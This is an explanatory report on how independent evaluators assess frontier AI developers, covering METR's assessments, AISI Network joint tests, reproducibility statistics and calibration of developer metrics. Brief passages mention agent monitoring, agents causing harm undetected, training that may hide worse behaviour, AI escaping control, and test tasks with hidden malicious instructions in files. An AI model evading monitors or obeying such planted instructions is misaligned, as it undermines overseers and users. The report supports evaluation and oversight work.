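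The exercise also takes safeguards into account. Two companies could use equally capable models but face very different risks if one monitors its models closely and limits their permissions while the other does neither. An assessment of the models alone would give both the same result. METR also found that the breadth of the exercise let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

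Because periodic rounds follow a schedule rather than model releases, a company cannot go a year without an assessment simply by withholding its best model.

Model-based assessment is still better for some purposes. It gives customers and regulators a result for the product they will use. It can also cover a new model as soon as it arrives, whereas with periodic rounds a company could start using a much stronger model the week after a round ends. A joint regime could address this by adding an assessment whenever a company's internal model beats the last one tested by an agreed margin.

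### What the design leaves weak

The pilot depended on the companies' goodwill. METR acknowledges that companies could leave silently, so readers cannot tell whether others started and dropped out. A missing company can seriously distort a judgement about the whole industry, since one badly run company is enough to cause an accident.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of four participating companies has a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident in a year, and that a fifth company, which left, has a 10 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent, among the four, and 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.9), or nearly 14 per cent, among all five. This is why good evidence about the remaining companies cannot make up for the departure of a riskier one.

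Another weakness is the companies' control over their non-public information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers can reasonably treat the report as the judgement of a well-informed outsider, but they cannot use it to rank the four companies or check the private evidence.

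METR did not have the same information about every company. One METR researcher had spent weeks testing the system that monitors Anthropic's agents, in a separate project that an Anthropic employee had initiated. METR hoped to do similar work at other companies. A company that records and shares more incidents also adds more to the incident count, so it can look worse than a secretive rival. To compare companies fairly, evaluators would have to ask all of them the same questions and publish which ones each company declined to answer.

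The findings also aged quickly, as METR had expected. In February, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. At roughly that rate, the time horizon of the best models would have grown by more than a third between the end of the assessment period and publication, and would have more than tripled by mid-November. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure.

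### What has happened since

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but by late November there was no public sign of a second round across several companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two past exercises, the pilot and one from August to October 2026. The dates of the second exercise match those of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic alone, which METR published on 5 November.

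In the newer investigation, METR interviewed Anthropic staff and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Improvement was measured with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

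METR was freer to disclose redactions this time, but it could publish less of the evidence behind its main conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. The agreement allowed METR to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

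Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious, since a report meant to reduce risk should not help speed up development. But outsiders cannot tell which reason explains any particular redaction.

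The terms of METR's work have improved unevenly. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were still working under an arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although the company redacted nothing. The review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have much broader access.

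METR's current proposal to developers covers three subjects: a company's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour; whether agents could do serious harm undetected; and how much automation is speeding up progress. The Anthropic investigation dealt with the third.

Examining four companies one after another, at 11 weeks each, would take 44 weeks, and the first results would be most of a year old by the end. Parallel teams would avoid the delay but require many more people, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. A short round across the industry and a long investigation at one company may therefore have to remain separate exercises for now.

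### What a round's report should state

Some people at METR doubt that the field is ready for formal audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, METR's Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape control. She thinks safety standards cannot develop if people must rely on opaque judgement. It is therefore important for a round's report to explain how evaluators reached their conclusions.

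In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard list of what such reports should contain. They drew it up from 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with ten experts. An audit card can be a separate document or part of a longer report. Adapted to a round across several developers, it would cover the following.

| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
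| Justifications | Why each test is good evidence for the ability or risk in question |
| Assumptions | The threats that evaluators had in mind, and any company statements they accepted without checking |
| Limitations | What the tests missed and how far the conclusions reach |
| Evaluators | Their expertise, background and possible biases |
| Scope | The companies, models and dates; when evaluators will repeat the round; what would make the findings obsolete |
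| Methods | How evaluators ran and scored the tests, and how to interpret the scores |
| Access and resources | For each company, the level of model access, the safeguard settings, the private information, and the time and computing power available |
| Integrity | Who selected and paid the evaluators, and who could withdraw, redact or veto |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work independently, how readers can request corrections, and what the key terms mean |

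Existing reports have large gaps. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 if it was absent, 1 for minimal detail and 2 for full detail. The average was 0.86. Limitations scored highest at 1.30, followed by scope at 1.25, while access and resources scored 0.35 and integrity 0.15. The scores measure how fully the reports describe an evaluation, so a weak evaluation could still score well if it was fully reported.

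METR's pilot report is unusually informative about integrity because it describes the silent exit option, the redactions and the effect of METR's relationships with the companies. Obsolescence, meaning when a report's conclusions stop holding, may be the most useful item for a recurring regime to add, since none of the 20 reports included it. For example, a round's report could state that its conclusions lapse after six months, or earlier if a participant starts using a substantially more capable model internally. Participants would then have to tell the evaluators when they start using such a model.

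Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reports take time that small teams may not have, and that readers still cannot easily verify what evaluators disclose. But much of a card stays the same from one round to the next, so evaluators in a standing regime could write those parts once and update only what has changed.

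## Whether different evaluators get the same result

A good report shows how one team arrived at its figures, but readers also need to know whether another team testing the same model for the same ability would get similar ones. Measurement scientists distinguish repeatability, which is how closely results agree when one evaluator repeats a test under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is how closely they agree when different evaluators run the test with their own staff, software and computers.

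AI test results vary even under identical conditions, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

### Variation within and between evaluators

The two kinds of variation add up:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

Here s_r² is the variance among one evaluator's repeated results, and s_L² is the variance between evaluators (L stands for laboratory). Their sum, s_R², is the variance among single results from different evaluators.

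In an invented example, three institutes test one model five times each and get mean scores of 40, 46 and 52 per cent. Within each institute the standard deviation is 3 points, so s_r² is 9. The variance of the three means is 36, but some of that is chance, because a mean of five runs has a variance of 9/5, or 1.8. Subtracting 1.8 from 36 gives s_L² = 34.2. Adding s_r² gives s_R² = 43.2, so s_R is about 6.6 points.

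If the results are normally distributed, two single results from the same institute should differ by more than 8.3 points only about one time in 20. For results from two different institutes, the equivalent margin is 18.2 points. A rise of 12 points between two models would therefore be convincing if one institute had tested both, but not if a different institute had tested each. Extra runs would hardly help, because even a thousand per institute would leave the differences between institutes at about 5.8 points. To reduce these differences, the institutes have to find out what they do differently.

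Three institutes are also too few to estimate precisely how much evaluators differ in general. The standard deviation of their means is 6 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 38. With ten institutes and the same standard deviation, the interval would be about 4 to 11.

### Checking one evaluator against the others

Laboratories that analyse food or blood can check themselves by measuring the same sample and comparing the results. The organisers of such a comparison turn each result into a z-score:

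z = (x − X) / σ

In the z-score, (x − X)/σ, x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value (the organisers' best estimate of the right answer), and σ is the standard deviation they consider acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and one of 3 or more in either direction requires investigation. If results vary normally with standard deviation σ, about one in 20 will fall beyond ±2 by chance, and about one in 370 beyond ±3.

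Suppose the organisers of the invented comparison had set X at 46 per cent and σ at 2.5 points. The outer two institutes would have z-scores of −2.4 and 2.4, so both would receive a warning. If the organisers had instead calculated σ from the three means, it would have been 6 points. The z-scores would then have been −1 and 1, and neither institute would have received a warning.

This problem is worst in small groups. When X and σ are the ordinary mean and standard deviation of the participants' own results, no z-score among n participants can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.15 for three institutes and 2.85 for ten. The Network has ten members, so even if all of them took part, none could reach the z-score limit of 3. A joint regime would have to set σ beforehand, based on how precise a result must be to support a decision about a capability threshold.

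### The Network's first two exercises

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. The US institute was among the participants only in the first.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore, with advice from other members | Nine members | The same nine members |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two agents, two judges and two models for hacking tests, all anonymised |
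| Languages | 14 in one benchmark | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual benchmark | Up to 699 prompts per language, testing safeguards | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
| Who ran the main tests | All three institutes; only the US ran the multilingual benchmark | Singapore; Australia and Japan also tested one language each | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
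| Sources of disagreement | Extraction of answers, length limits, prompts | Translation and marking | Marking, translation, sampling settings and faulty tasks |

Only the first exercise has a published comparison of scores from several institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that teams from Singapore, the UK and the US tested Llama, an openly available model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. The model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in the UK's and 96.4 in the US's, although Singapore and the US used the same eight examples.

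The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to differences in the software that extracts its final answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent, and the standard deviation of the three results fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. A z-score could have flagged the problem. With the average of the British and American results as X and an illustrative σ of 2 points, Singapore's z-score is −2.85 for its first result and 0.3 for its corrected one.

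The teams' results differed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which the text does not always contain the answer. The teams had deliberately written different prompts for it. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The Singapore and UK teams gave only basic instructions, and the model scored 77.5 and 73.3 respectively. The gap came from different amounts of elicitation, not from a mistake by any team. Identical prompts would have closed the gap but also hidden how much the model's performance depends on the prompt.

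The American and British scores were 9.4 points apart, but their stated margins of error were 0.3 and 0.4. These margins cover only chance variation within one set-up, so a reader who saw only one result would have had no warning that another competent team might get a very different score.

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of acceptable responses in every language was within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English rate for both models. Singapore ran the tests three times in English and twice in Japanese, and found the results consistent enough to use a single run per language for the analysis.

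Australia and Japan also ran the tests themselves, in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese, to see whether a different computing environment affected the results, but Vij and colleagues do not include a comparison with Singapore's scores among their main findings. They report that human markers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, so human marking isn't perfectly repeatable.

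### The third exercise: fraud and leaks

The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another on hacking.

For the first strand, Singapore ran two models as agents, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B). Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless but exposed the agent to a hidden malicious instruction, for instance in a file it had to read. A third group was harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a set of messages when one contained a password.

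Model A passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and between 33 and 57 per cent depending on the language. Model B averaged 23 per cent, with a range of 14 to 35. These figures come from one run per language, and a difference of two points is only about three tasks.

Some of the differences between languages probably come from translation. In Telugu, about 14 per cent of Model A's leak tasks failed for technical reasons, compared with 1.3 per cent in English. Some failed because an agent converted a name back into English letters and the tool, which expected Telugu script, found no match. An evaluator using a different translation could have got a different score for the same model.

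The marking introduced larger differences. Two judge models and human markers scored each agent's record. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. In one group of English leak tasks with hidden instructions, Japan's staff gave an agent a pass rate of 84 per cent, while a judge model marking the same records gave it 28 per cent.

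Human evaluators also disagreed. The chapters by Japan and Australia both give English pass rates for what appear to be the same records, and they agree to within four percentage points on eight of ten groups of tasks. But on the 25 harmless requests that were easy to mishandle, Japan reports that Model B passed 28 per cent (seven) and Australia reports 12 per cent (three). Australia attributes its low figure mainly to failed tool calls, so the two teams may have treated technical failures differently.

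Seah and colleagues also found that some markers forced every case into pass or fail, while others more readily chose "not applicable". They recommend agreeing beforehand on how to mark ambiguous cases. For instance, markers need to know whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

### The third exercise: hacking

The hacking strand came closer to a test of reproducibility because three members ran it: the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia. They tested two open models, E and F, on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode, an easier one. In each task, the model had to find hidden text by breaking into a system or solving a puzzle. All three members started with the same set-up of ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. Each then changed different conditions.

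Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did the same on 45. Much of this variation cancels out over a whole benchmark. The standard deviation of Model F's success rate between passes through the tasks was about 2 percentage points on Cybench and as high as 5.5 on Intercode, depending on the prompt. The 3 points in the invented example are therefore realistic. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five runs per institute would be a reasonable start for a joint round.

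The exercise gives no estimate of s_L because Seah and colleagues do not report separate scores for the three members. Their preferred statistical model has terms for the benchmark, the AI model, the token budget, the tools, the prompt and the temperature, but not for the institute. Because the institutes varied different conditions, a difference between two institutes could be mistaken for the effect of a prompt or temperature setting.

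Temperature mattered most among the conditions they varied. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed, probably because Model F had additional settings that ruled out improbable words at every temperature. Two evaluators who agreed on the temperature but overlooked those settings could still get different results. The paper's list of key findings and UK AISI's website summary, *International joint testing exercise*, contradict the detailed results by attributing the decline to Model F.

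Evaluators can also agree on a wrong result. Both models failed one Intercode task in all ten attempts because the test environment could not reach a file on the internet, although the file opened in an ordinary browser. In another task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of such faults appeared in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's, though some of those attempts would have failed anyway. Any institute that used the same environment would have recorded the same failures, and its z-score would have shown close agreement with the others. To find such errors, people have to read the transcripts and confirm that every task can be solved.

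### The American and British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US and UK institutes took a different approach with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the evaluation joint, and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" in parallel, covering biology, cyber attacks, software development and safeguards.

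Dividing the work this way allows more to be tested, and each institute can use its own expertise. But if two institutes run different tests, comparing their scores does not show whether either result is reproducible. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested a version of OpenAI's o1, covering biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Both tests are now mainly of historical interest, since far stronger models have replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. But they covered leading commercial models of the time, which the Network's exercises mostly did not.

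### What the institutes have agreed on

Members of the Network met in San Diego in December 2025 and published their points of agreement in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
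- They should adapt the test conditions to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- They should build in quality checks, such as reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- They should support the validity of their results, for instance with estimates of uncertainty.
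- They should consider different languages and cultures.

These principles are sensible but too general to ensure that two institutes get the same score. In the SQuAD2.0 test, for example, all three teams could have followed them all and still got scores nine points apart.

Members also listed five open questions: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what evaluators should prioritise when resources are short, which information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as models.

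In July 2026 the Network (NAAIMES) published more detailed guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). Several of its recommendations address problems from the joint exercises. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, which would have exposed the judge model that gave 28 per cent where people gave 84. Evaluators who refine a prompt or scoring guide are also advised to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The document does not settle whether cheaper, reduced versions of an evaluation are good practice, which matters to small institutes that want to repeat a larger institute's work.

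The guidance covers only existing automated evaluations. It excludes safeguard testing, assessments that need specialist knowledge, studies of how much AI helps people, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. Decisions about dangerous capabilities depend heavily on these kinds of test. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results.

Individual members addressed some of the open questions in accompanying papers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of these papers. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start from the decision their work will inform, run light tests first and test further only if the results justify it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that people use AI through applications, so tests of a system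 should reflect the setting in which people will use it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's ISED, recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. This is good advice, but they show only how much a score might change with a different set of similar questions. The first exercise showed that differences between evaluators can be many times larger than the margins they report, so a joint report should give both the margins and the differences.

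ISED also proposes withholding some test questions from the public to keep them out of training data. It leaves open how many to withhold, but argues that the risk would fall substantially only if the proportion were large. The more questions evaluators withhold, the harder it is for outsiders to repeat an evaluation. ISED suggests sharing sensitive material with trusted parties under suitable controls. The Network's members are obvious candidates, and they could then check one another's results on the withheld tasks.

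### Methods or frontier capabilities

The three exercises tested methods far more than models, as their organisers intended. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that the third was about improving testing, "not ranking models". In the first, the participants knew that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. In the third, the hacking tests used openly released models that solved only about a tenth of the Cybench tasks, and the report does not name any of the models tested.

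The exercises were worthwhile as work on evaluation methods. They uncovered faults that a single institute might have missed, and the comparison of GSM8K scores is a rare public example of evaluators finding out why their results differed. The exercises provide very little evidence, however, about what the most capable models of 2026 can do.

They also leave the central question about reproducibility mostly unanswered, because none of them put a leading model through difficult tests at several institutes and reported each institute's results separately. A round designed to answer it could give every institute the same checkpoint and the same definition sheet. Each institute would first test the model with its own software, without seeing the others' results. The institutes would then compare transcripts, settle their differences and run the test again. The spread in the first results would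 show how much independent evaluators differ, and the spread after the rerun would show how much of that difference they can remove.

Starting with short tasks would limit the compute such a round needs. Five attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, at up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, would use less than a billion tokens per institute. Five repeats of a ten-attempt series on UK AISI's 32-step network attack could use five billion tokens.

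The Network does not appear to have held a fourth exercise. After the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, UK AISI said the next step was further guidance, especially on agents, and did not mention another joint test.

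## Checking developers' figures against independent measurements

Developers test their models far more often than outsiders can. A company may measure every checkpoint it saves, while an independent evaluator sees only a few. In calibration, the evaluator measures a checkpoint that the developer has also measured, and comparing the two results helps readers judge the developer's other results.

### Calibrating one checkpoint

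The developer first freezes a checkpoint so that both parties test the same model. They agree on a definition sheet and then test separately. Each records its result and uncertainty before seeing the other's, because a team that knows the other result may look for errors only when its own figure disagrees.

The evaluator then subtracts its result from the developer's and works out how large a difference chance alone could produce. If the actual difference is larger, the two teams read transcripts together to find the cause, as the Singaporean, British and American institutes did with their mathematics scores. The two teams then correct the developer's series or, if they cannot explain the difference, publish the series with a warning.

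Measurement laboratories use a standard score to judge the difference:

E_n = (x_dev − x_ref) / √(U_dev² + U_ref²)

Here x_dev is the developer's result, x_ref is the reference measurement, and each U is the uncertainty of a result, given as half the width of its 95 per cent interval. By convention, an E_n score between −1 and 1 means that the two results do not demonstrably disagree. The z-score that organisers use to compare several laboratories depends on a tolerance they choose, whereas E_n depends on the uncertainties the two parties declare.

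Suppose a developer reports a success rate of 62 per cent and an evaluator finds 54 per cent, each on its own random sample of 200 tasks from the same pool. For a success rate p on n tasks, the uncertainty U is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 6.7 points for the developer and 6.9 for the evaluator. Combined as the root of the sum of their squares, these give 9.6 points. E_n is the 8-point difference divided by 9.6, or about 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1 for a disagreement. If the success rates were the same on 800 tasks each, the combined uncertainty would halve to 4.8 points and E_n would rise to about 1.7, which is a disagreement.

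The gap is 8 points in both cases. With 200 tasks, the true difference could plausibly be from −2 to 18 points, so a score of 0.8 does little to confirm the developer's figure. A party can improve its chance of passing by measuring imprecisely, since a larger uncertainty U lowers the score. A regime should therefore set a maximum uncertainty before testing starts.

Parties can also declare too little uncertainty. The American and British scores on the reading test SQuAD2.0 would give an E_n of about 19 if the institutes' stated margins were 95 per cent uncertainties. The scores differed because of the prompts. A high E_n shows that something differed between the tests, but not that either team made a mistake.

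### When both parties use the same tasks

The formula assumes that the two results vary independently. If both parties use the same 200 tasks, this is no longer true, because a hard task is likely to defeat the model in both tests and an easy one is likely to let it succeed in both. The formula then overstates how far apart chance could push the scores. A paired comparison avoids this by looking at the results task by task. In this invented example, the totals are again 62 and 54 per cent:

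| | Evaluator: success | Evaluator: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: success | 100 | 24 | 124 |
| Developer: failure | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The 168 tasks with matching results say nothing about which score is higher. Call the 24 tasks that succeeded only for the developer b, and the 8 that succeeded only for the evaluator c. The difference is (b − c)/n, or 8 points, and its 95 per cent uncertainty is

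U_d = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This comes to 5.4 points. The 8-point difference is about 1.5 times as large, so the paired comparison finds a disagreement with only 200 tasks, while separate samples of that size did not. It also identifies the 32 transcripts that the teams should read first. If each party makes several attempts per task, they can compare their success rates on each task in the same way.

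### Correcting the rest of the series

The remedy for a discrepancy depends on its cause. If the developer's harness lets the model retry a failed command and the evaluator's does not, both results are valid, and each should be labelled with its set-up. If the developer's scoring software accepted wrong answers, the developer should rescore its old transcripts with corrected software.

Without the old transcripts, the parties have to assume how the difference they found at one checkpoint carries over to the others. If the developer later reports 90 per cent, subtracting the same 8 points gives 82 per cent. But an error of that kind may shrink as scores approach 100 per cent, and statisticians often allow for this by working with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The difference between 62 and 54 per cent is 0.33 on that scale, and subtracting 0.33 from the log-odds of 90 per cent gives about 87 per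 cent. Only a further comparison at a higher-scoring checkpoint could show which correction is better.

Public results rarely allow even the first step. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's own run with the official harness, while ARC Prize reported 7.8 per cent. OpenAI used the public games, whereas ARC Prize bases its verified scores on unpublished ones. The gap could exist because the public games are easier, because the model had met them in training, or because the two parties ran the test differently. OpenAI's preferred memory settings changed its own score by far more than 5.5 points, so a different set-up could easily create or hide a gap of this size. Both parties would have to run both set-ups on the same unpublished games to calibrate OpenAI's figure.

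### AI's share of AI research

Calibration is hardest when a developer measures its own work. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its Claude models lead. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the underlying scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

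The index is the share of work at AL4. It rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

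Using a separate model for the ratings prevents the investigator from rating its own findings, but two Claude models may share the same blind spots. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of having AI assess AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

The result also depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between AL3 and AL4. Since more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, at least 64 per cent must have been at AL3. If a slightly more generous rater moved a tenth of the AL3 work to AL4, the index would rise from 26 to more than 32 per cent without any change in what Claude did.

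An outside check could correct for this. If the rater wrongly promotes a fraction f of the work below AL4 and misses a fraction m of the work at AL4, then

true share = (reported share − f) / (1 − f − m)

If both error rates were 10 per cent, a reported 26 per cent would mean a true share of 20 per cent. Assuming that Anthropic used the same rater in February, that month's figure suggests that f was much lower then, because wrongly promoting 10 per cent of the work would have pushed the index far above 1 per cent. This is some evidence that the rise is real, but f may have grown since February if more of the work now lies close to the line.

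Outside experts could estimate f and m by rating a random sample of the tasks from the original records, without seeing Claude's ratings. A sample of 400 tasks would measure a share of 26 per cent to within about 4 points. The experts would need enough access to see what the employees did, because a task description alone does not show how closely someone directed the AI. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that embedded evaluators will monitor metrics such as these. Rating a sample afresh would be a much stronger check than reviewing the company's totals.

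### Why shares of AI-written code are not comparable

Shares of AI-written code seem simpler to check, since anyone can count lines. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted.

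The figures are from different dates, so they cannot be compared directly. Figures for the same month would not be enough either, because the share of code written by AI can be defined in different ways. Google's researchers had earlier defined a related measure as the number of characters from accepted AI suggestions divided by the total of those characters and the ones people typed, excluding copied and pasted text. That definition suits an editor that completes a programmer's lines, while a share of merged code suits agents that write whole files.

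Two companies with identical working practices could report different shares of AI-written code because they count differently. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines of code, of which AI drafted 900 and people wrote 100. People also rewrote 300 of the AI's lines before merging. AI's share is 90 per cent if the team counts first drafts and 60 per cent if it counts who wrote the merged version. It could be 100 per cent if the team credits each whole file to whoever started it.

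Headlines about the same Anthropic report give different figures for how much code Claude writes. The Next Web's is *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's puts the share at over 90 per cent. To compare companies, an evaluator would have to apply one counting rule to a sample of each company's code history, including the edits people made before merging.

Even a comparable share would reveal little about the value of the code. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, but The State of AI notes the company's caveat that lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

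### From a share of work to a rate of progress

A company can automate much of its work without speeding up very much. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, explains why. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With p at 26 per cent, even an unlimited s gives only 1.35. The true effect at Anthropic could be larger, because AI also helps with the work it does not lead. It could be smaller if people have to spend more time checking. The Next Web reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck there.

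METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Anthropic itself had estimated at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku estimate because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Data that include unreleased models are better suited to judging progress inside the company.

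METR's estimate is less independent than it may appear, however, because it uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, that version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its overlap with public data is too small for its scores to be comparable with Epoch's own. METR therefore checked the company's analysis more thoroughly than the scores behind it. An E_n score comparing 1.7 with 1.9 would also be misleading, since the two estimates share much of their data.

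The result also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across alternative analytical choices. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, they would account for some of the apparent acceleration. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index measures easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

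The uncertainty matters because one condition of Anthropic's threshold for automated research is progress at twice the earlier rate. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it had exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

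Measurements of this quality cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The check changed the qualification more than the number, and the qualification mattered more for a decision about a threshold.

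### Testing people's estimates of their own speed

Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size and how it framed the questions.

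METR's doubts stem partly from a randomised trial it ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

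The trial provided a measurement to check self-reports against, and the self-reports were wrong even about the direction of the effect. But subtracting those 39 points can't correct later surveys, because the error was measured in a small group of experts using the tools of early 2025. People may judge the effects of newer tools more or less accurately.

METR repeated the experiment with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that these models did speed developers up, but that the method had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work much faster.

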